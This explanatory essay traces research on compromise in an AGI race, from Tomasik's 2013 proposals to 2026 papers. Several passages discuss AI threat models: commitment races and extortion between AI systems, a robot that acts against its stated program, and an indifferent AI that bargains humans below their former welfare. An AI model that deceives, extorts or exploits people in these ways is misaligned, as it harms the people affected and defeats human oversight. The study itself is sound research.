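Early steps in an AGI race may meet a condition like this, for example when each side decides whether to move faster than the two had agreed. The last step cannot, because a side about to win everything faces no later round in which the other could retaliate. If both sides can see the last step coming, they also have less reason to cooperate at the step before it, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about when the race will end helps sustain cooperation, but less and less as AGI gets closer. Fearon similarly argues that repetition does not help the gunslingers, because a dead one cannot retaliate.

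Rivals can still try to reduce the advantage of cheating early. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible AI agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. An agreement that keeps this advantage small gives the other side time to respond.

Tomasik's rule in the essay on niceness is to help people with other values when this requires little sacrifice, and to stop if they defect. He also appeals to reputation, social norms and the possibility that one's own values are mistaken. He admits that niceness can fail, and gives the example of Barack Obama, who in his view repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing back. He also warns that it is hard to check whether a government has made a concession or only done what it already planned.

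### Values that people will not sell

Some people refuse to trade on matters they hold sacred, such as a holy site or a position on abortion. According to Tomasik, offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. They are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another, so he thinks a deal remains possible if the parties don't insist on a single currency.

This reply works when each side can offer something the other regards as sacred. In the earlier examples, the suffering reducers mostly offer stars, planets and political support. A nature lover who regards wilderness as sacred might find such an offer insulting, so the suffering reducers would have to offer something the nature lover also holds sacred, perhaps the permanent protection of a particular forest.

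### Deals across space

Distance would make any agreement harder to maintain. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he says is 110 million light-years across. The most distant galaxies would transmit digital copies of their representatives, which would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take another 55 million years to travel back. If the supercluster stayed together for 10¹² years, the congress could hold roughly 10,000 rounds. Tomasik notes that this ignores the expansion of space, which could reduce the number. For a congress of the Milky Way alone, each round would take only about 100,000 years.

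Sending the messages may be the easier part. Tomasik cites a range of 720 light-years for a 22-terawatt signal and suggests relaying messages from star to star. He says range grows with the square root of power. By that rule, a direct signal across 55 million light-years would need about 130 billion terawatts, roughly 1/3,000 of the figure he gives for the Sun's output.

Verification is much harder. The congress could send inspectors, but a galaxy that had broken the deal could destroy them and lie about it at the next session. Tomasik prefers to have every faction present in every galaxy in proportion to its power, so that they can watch each other. This arrangement fails if one faction wipes out the others in some galaxy, and he doubts that distant allies could find out or intervene.

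He therefore concludes that the easiest time to divide the light cone is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The factions could each take a region, or they could send out identical probes that carry the terms of the compromise everywhere, so that no faction could cheat by colonising more than its share. Identical probes would also address the commitment problem, since no human winner would need to keep a promise if carrying out the deal were one of the AI's own goals. But the AI would have to keep these goals for billions of years while it learned and changed. Tomasik calls this "very tricky", and he later put the chance that an AI with human values would preserve them indefinitely at only 5%, a deliberately low figure.

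### Changing the parties and their institutions

Several proposals in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* would make rivals more trustworthy before the decisive moment. The most original is moral blending, in which ecologists and welfarists come to care about each other's aims. Whichever side won would then want roughly what the compromise would have given them, so no court would be needed to enforce it. Tomasik compares this to love and anger, which commit people to actions that calculation alone might not support.

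Both sides should welcome blending if it reflects the balance of power. But a side does even better if it stays firm while its rival softens, so blending can itself become a prisoner's dilemma. Tomasik notices part of this problem when he mentions religious groups that discourage close contact with outsiders because members might drift away.

Transparency helps with both secrets and broken promises. Tomasik recalls the physicist Leó Szilárd's suggestion that a country might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing a surprise attack. AI is harder to monitor than missiles, however. An extract from the book *Singularity Rising*, quoted in the discussion under the forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, describes a president who expects both powers to build fake AI programmes for inspectors while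 continuing the real ones in secret. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so effective inspection would expose a state's military and economic secrets.

Tomasik also recommends democracy, trade and international institutions, though he adds that people accept a democratic bargain only if they trust others to uphold it. In the long term, he hopes for a world government able to enforce agreements between states, which could include a deal over AI if that government existed before anyone won the race. In the meantime, he favours clear rules, monitoring and assurances that states will keep dealing with each other. In a recent step in this direction, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according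 to the think tank CNAS (2026).

He is less sure about teaching people game theory. It can help them design better agreements, but in some experiments people who calculate carefully cooperate less. On balance, he expects more understanding to help.

### A deliberately low estimate

In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), Tomasik tries to estimate the value of such work. He starts with a 40% chance that humanity survives dangers other than AI over the next few centuries and a 20% chance that it then develops strong AI. He multiplies these by a 5% chance that the AI takes on human values, a 5% chance that it keeps them, a 10% chance that nations compete to build it, and a 10% chance that 10 billion work-years of effort (50 million people working for 200 years) would turn that competition into compromise.

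Compromise between two superpowers would then reduce suffering by about 1 part in 1,000. Tomasik supposes that the future would contain X units of suffering if one power won and 1.02X if the other did, an average of 1.01X, and that a deal would lower this to 1.009X. He allows a 10% chance that the difference between the two powers' values would last. He also assumes that efforts to promote cooperation have a 65% chance of helping and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, which gives a factor of 0.3. Multiplying everything gives 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering averted per work-year.

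To estimate the amount of suffering at stake, he starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of 10⁴⁸ years of experience. He supposes that one part in 100,000 of this experience is negative, that a future this large has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and that people today have a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being in a position to influence it. This leaves 10²⁵ years of suffering. Multiplying the two results gives 60,000 years of suffering averted per work-year. The table shows how this figure changes if one input changes and the others stay the same.

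| Input | Tomasik's figure | Changed to | Years of suffering averted per work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that we can influence so vast a future | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 6 billion |
| Chance that so vast a future happens | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 6 million |
| Chance that humanity develops strong AI | 20% | 100% | 300,000 |
| Chance that promoting cooperation helps | 65% | 50% | 0 |
| Chance that promoting cooperation helps | 65% | 45% | −20,000 |

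The size of the answer depends mostly on the first two inputs, which are little more than guesses. Whether it is positive or negative depends on whether efforts to promote cooperation do more good than harm.

Tomasik warns readers not to compare the result with ordinary estimates of charities' cost-effectiveness, because his inputs are "so noisy and arbitrary" and cover only one narrow path into the future. He adds that if physics allowed infinite computation, the same method would give every second of such work infinite value. He puts more weight on the general argument that cooperation would leave later generations better able to handle problems no one can yet foresee.

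The figure is also not a lower bound, because the paths he leaves out could lead to harms as well as benefits. For example, he says in *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* that more surveillance and stronger governments would probably make space colonisation more likely by reducing the risk of catastrophe. For someone whose main aim is to reduce suffering, that could outweigh the gain.

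## From promoting compromise to preventing AI conflict, 2017 to 2026

Tomasik's proposal included no way to make the winner of a race keep its promises. In 2017, two researchers described forms of compromise that avoid this problem. Caspar Oesterheld, who also wrote a section of Tomasik's essay on niceness, studied agents who never meet and so make no promises to each other. Andrew Critch studied rivals who jointly build one machine that carries out their agreement.

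### Cooperating without contact

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without talking to one another. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. D leaves the sender $5 better off whatever the others do. But each person gets $38 (19 × $2) if everyone replies C, compared with $5 if everyone replies D.

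Hofstadter also tells the recipients that they think alike about such strange problems. Oesterheld argues that each should then reply C, because one person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Suppose that choosing C instead of D raises by q the probability that each of the others chooses C. The expected benefit is $38 × q and the cost is $5, so C is better if q exceeds about 13%. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

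Oesterheld applies it to a universe, or a set of universes, large enough to contain many similar reasoners who can never contact each other. A suffering reducer might live in a place where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a happy, artistic society, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art might live in a world that is already very interesting but full of suffering that she could relieve with little effort. If the two reason alike, one agent's generosity is evidence that the other is generous too, and both can expect what Oesterheld calls "gains from compromise".

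The exchange resembles the one between the ecologists and the welfarists, but nobody negotiates. Each round in Tomasik's congress of galaxies took 110 million years, while Oesterheld's agents send no messages. Oesterheld's argument requires people to act on what their choices indicate about other agents' choices, as well as on what they cause, and decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational. People would also have to guess what distant agents value. Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little between agents on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. It therefore offers little help to two rivals in an AGI race.

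The niceness essay shows that Oesterheld and Tomasik worked together, but the 2017 paper's references do not include Tomasik. It is uncertain how much the paper's argument draws on the 2013 essay.

### One machine with two owners

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, perhaps rival states, who could build one AI system to serve them both instead of racing. Following a theorem of John Harsanyi's, they could have the system maximise a fixed weighted sum of their values. Critch proves that this is generally inefficient when the parties have different beliefs, because both would expect to do better under some other policy. An efficient system uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. Over time, it also gives more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the system observes.

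Suppose the ecologists and welfarists start with equal weights, and the ecologists give a positive result on a coming test an 80% chance while the welfarists give it 40%. After a positive result, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so the ecologists have two-thirds of the priority. After a negative result, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, so they have a quarter. By their own beliefs, the ecologists expect an average of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58%, and the welfarists expect the same share for themselves by theirs. Each side expects to end up with more than the half it started with, as in a bet that both sides expect to win.

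In Fearon's model of war, two sides that are each too confident of winning may find no deal that satisfies both, whereas in Critch's model, disagreement gives the owners of a machine something extra to trade. However, Critch assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still disagrees, so neither can bluff. The owners must also be unable to tamper with the machine, because an owner whose predictions kept failing would steadily lose influence and have a strong reason to reprogram it.

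### From missed gains to disaster

In January 2020, the institute that Tomasik had helped to start published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on what happens when bargaining goes badly wrong. It covers AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such systems, or the people using them, might fight, coerce each other or carry out terrible threats. Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargaining could grow enormously as the bargainers become more powerful.

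Tomasik appears in neither the agenda's reference list nor its acknowledgements. Clifton does thank Carl Shulman, whose ideas Tomasik drew on heavily, and both writers take their explanations of war from Fearon. Clifton also based one section on notes by Oesterheld, who is another link to Tomasik. These connections make some influence plausible, but shared sources and colleagues could explain the resemblance just as well.

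Clifton's first worked example, taken from Powell, is a simulated conflict. Countries A and B dispute an indivisible territory worth d to each. A would win a war with probability p, and war would reduce each country's payoff by c. Fighting is worth pd − c to A and (1 − p)d − c to B. If both trust a war simulator in which A wins a fraction p of the runs, they can run it once and give the territory to the winner. This is worth pd to A and (1 − p)d to B, which is c more than war for each. With d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 20, war is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, while the simulation is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

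Like Fearon, Clifton considers indivisible stakes a less plausible cause of war than secrecy and broken promises. Both problems remain in the example, because the countries must agree on p and the loser must hand over the territory.

The simulation also shows how the emphasis had changed since 2013. Its only benefit is avoiding the cost of fighting. Tomasik's wildlife race has no such cost, so the simulation would be worth no more there than the race itself.

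Avoiding war can be harder when strength is secret. Clifton cites Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who found that a peaceful settlement then exists only if war is destructive enough. Each side might be as strong as it says, so the settlement has to offer each side what it could expect from fighting at its greatest possible strength.

AI systems might trust each other more easily than states do if they could read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz described a program for the one-shot prisoner's dilemma that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical to it. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting a different one. This could help at the last step of a race, when there is no later chance to retaliate. But the players also have to know that the code controls what happens. In Clifton's example, two robots make their moves by pressing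 buttons, and a robot's program might output one move while the robot presses the button for the other.

### Commitment races and extortion

Binding commitments can also be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. In Clifton's version, each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each therefore wants to do it first, but if both do it at once, they crash. AI systems or their overseers might similarly rush to commit to carrying out a threat unless they get their way. Clifton calls this a commitment race, a term taken from Daniel Kokotajlo.

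Transparency could ease such races, because a country under close observation would find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret. It could also make them worse, because a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which each side carries out its threat only if the other refuses a split calculated with a bargaining rule such as Nash's. This fails if the two sides choose different rules. In the 20–80 wildlife dispute, the welfarists do best under equal sacrifice, which gives them 35.9, and the ecologists do best by splitting the surplus, which gives them 90.6. No deal on the frontier gives both sides that much. If each had committed to its favourite rule, both would have to carry out their threats over a difference of a few points.

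The 2013 essay does not analyse extortion, which means committing to make things worse for someone unless they concede. Tomasik wanted binding commitments because his deals could not work without them, but such commitments would also make extortion work. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off and comes too late to change the victim's decision, so a rational victim can often ignore the threat. The victim cannot safely do so if the threatener is unable to back down. Clifton therefore warns that research on credible commitment could make threats more likely and more effective.

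This matters especially for s-risks, because an extortionist can pressure people who care about suffering by threatening to cause it. A faction that does not care about suffering can reduce it without giving up much, as Tomasik's trades require, but can increase it just as readily.

A threat can do damage even if nobody carries it out. Suppose that in the 20–80 dispute the ecologists could bind themselves, without loss to themselves, to leave the welfarists at −20 if the talks failed, which is 20 points worse for the welfarists than total defeat. The Nash solution would move from about (33.3, 88.9) to (20, 96). The welfarists would then get only what they could expect from the race, losing their whole gain from compromise.

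One defence that Clifton discusses is Tobias Baumann's idea of surrogate goals. The target of a threat adopts an additional goal that it does not really value, so that threateners will aim at that goal instead. For illustration, a suffering reducer's AI might act as if the manufacture of some harmless object were as bad as torture. These are Clifton's payoffs:

| Outcome | Target's true payoff | Threatener's payoff |
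|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target gives in to either kind of threat | −5 | 5 |
| The target refuses and the threatener attacks the true goal | −10 | −2 |
| The target refuses and the threatener attacks the surrogate goal | 0 | −1.9 |

A rational threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate because attacking it does the threatener slightly less harm. If the target refuses, nothing of real value is harmed, but the target still loses 5 whenever it gives in. The surrogate also makes threats slightly more tempting, since on these figures threatening it is worthwhile if the target gives in more than 27.5% of the time, compared with 28.6% for the true goal.

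The threatener also has to believe that the target will act on the surrogate goal. Clifton adds that the target might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third, and end up giving away far more than with only one.

### Moral trade and its limits

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, returns to the gains from compromise. It discusses moral trade, in which people with different moral views make an exchange that improves the outcome according to each of their views. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, and they doubt that most people will agree on which futures those are. They therefore think the most likely way to reach a very good future is through trade between people with different moral views.

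In their main example, most people want a familiar kind of utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach. Both get nearly everything they want, because one galaxy is almost enough for the majority. The minority could get this deal even if it were very small.

Some groups with different values need the same resources but could share them by producing a "hybrid good". If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. If each group considered these beings 90% as good as its own ideal, using all the resources for them would be worth 90 out of 100 to each group, compared with 50 from an even split. Tomasik's staple with room for paperclips inside is also a hybrid good.

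In its essay, Forethought is less hopeful about views that are linear in resources, for which the last galaxy is worth as much as the first. People with two such views have little to gain from trading with each other if each has a different, exact idea of the best use for a galaxy. Similar values do not necessarily help. In the essay's example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

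Linear views may also become more common. People with enormous wealth will already have most of what they want in limited amounts, so their remaining desires will be the ones that no amount can satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a Nash bargain struck now could therefore differ from one struck later, when people are harder to satisfy. This is a reason to settle early, whereas Tomasik thought a growing movement should be wary of settling too soon.

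They suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would solve Tomasik's enforcement problem. They worry more about threats. In their example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the benefits of trade if bad outcomes weigh much more than good ones. For instance, if 1% of all resources went into harm and each unit of harm counted 100 times as much as a unit of good, the harm would outweigh everything the other 99% could achieve.

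Suffering reducers hold a view of this kind, and for such views MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade is unlikely to produce a mostly great future unless threats can be prevented. They think preventing threats is worth major sacrifices, but they are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats.

Their bibliography lists Toby Ord's 2015 paper on moral trade and a 2013 post by Paul Christiano, but nothing by Tomasik. Tomasik had also drawn on earlier work by both Ord and Christiano.

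### A loser that can still retaliate

All these bargains depend on what happens if talks fail. Tomasik assumed that the loser of the race would get nothing, but Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt this where both sides have nuclear weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. A weaker state can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

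Fearon therefore thinks that even huge economic growth from AGI would not allow one nuclear power to conquer another. A disarming first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. A country facing a near-perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs across the border.

Both sides would gain less from compromise if the loser kept something. Suppose the loser of the wildlife race at even odds could always keep 20 points, while the winner took the most that the frontier then allowed. The race would be worth about 55 to the welfarists and 58 to the ecologists, instead of 50 each. The Nash deal worked out earlier, worth about 60.8 to the welfarists and 63.1 to the ecologists, would still be better for both, but by only about 6 and 5 points instead of 11 and 13. But the threat of retaliation would make the deal easier to enforce.

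But Fearon is writing about conquering countries. A winner that left its rivals alone on Earth might still be able to settle other galaxies without them. Fearon also expects AGI to put biological and chemical weapons within reach of individuals and small groups, which would enable many more people to extort others.

### When one side no longer needs the other

Two papers from 2026 treat people as weaker than AI. In the more hopeful one, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants something they have, such as zinc for making paperclips. It trades with them if they can punish theft. If they can't punish it but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less to avoid driving them away. If they are trapped, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing.

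People have some leverage even over an AI with no long-term interest in them, because it cannot steal what they have not yet made. They can threaten to produce only what they need to survive unless the AI pays them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

These arguments all assume that the AI wants what people produce. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks what happens when the AI no longer needs people. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, meaning what it would get without a deal, and that can be worse than what it had before the two met. Both sides could therefore accept a peaceful deal that leaves people worse off than they were before AI.

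In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. Without people, the AI could produce only a fraction θ of its full output. People need a share x of the resources to be as well off as before. If they can destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output when talks fail, an AI that does not care about them will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

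Suppose people need 10% of the resources and can do the AI no damage. An AI that relies on them for 30% of its output could accept such a deal. If it relied on them for only 5%, people would also need to be able to destroy more than 5% of its potential output for the AI to accept. As the AI grows more productive, the same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output, so this leverage shrinks unless people's capacity to do damage grows too.

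Even if the condition is met, an AI with enough bargaining power could still push people below their former standard of living. Competition between AIs would raise people's share to no more than 1 − θ, the most that their cooperation is worth. Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the alignment needed to keep people that well off approaches perfection as the AI becomes more capable.

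Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable and that people's power to harm it will not keep up. Mohseni also accepts that an AI able to get all it wants without taking anything people have could leave them no worse off. Mohseni cites Nash and Fearon but not Tomasik. Tomasik's small movement could bargain with its chance of winning the race, whereas people in Mohseni's model can bargain only with their usefulness to the AI and their ability to harm it, and they could lose both.

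Like a state facing a rising rival, people who expect worse terms later may halt the development of a more independent AI, even when continuing could benefit both sides. A binding promise about how to divide the benefits later would prevent this loss. Mohseni recommends developing ways to make such promises while people can still halt the AI, because a stronger AI would also have more power over the terms.
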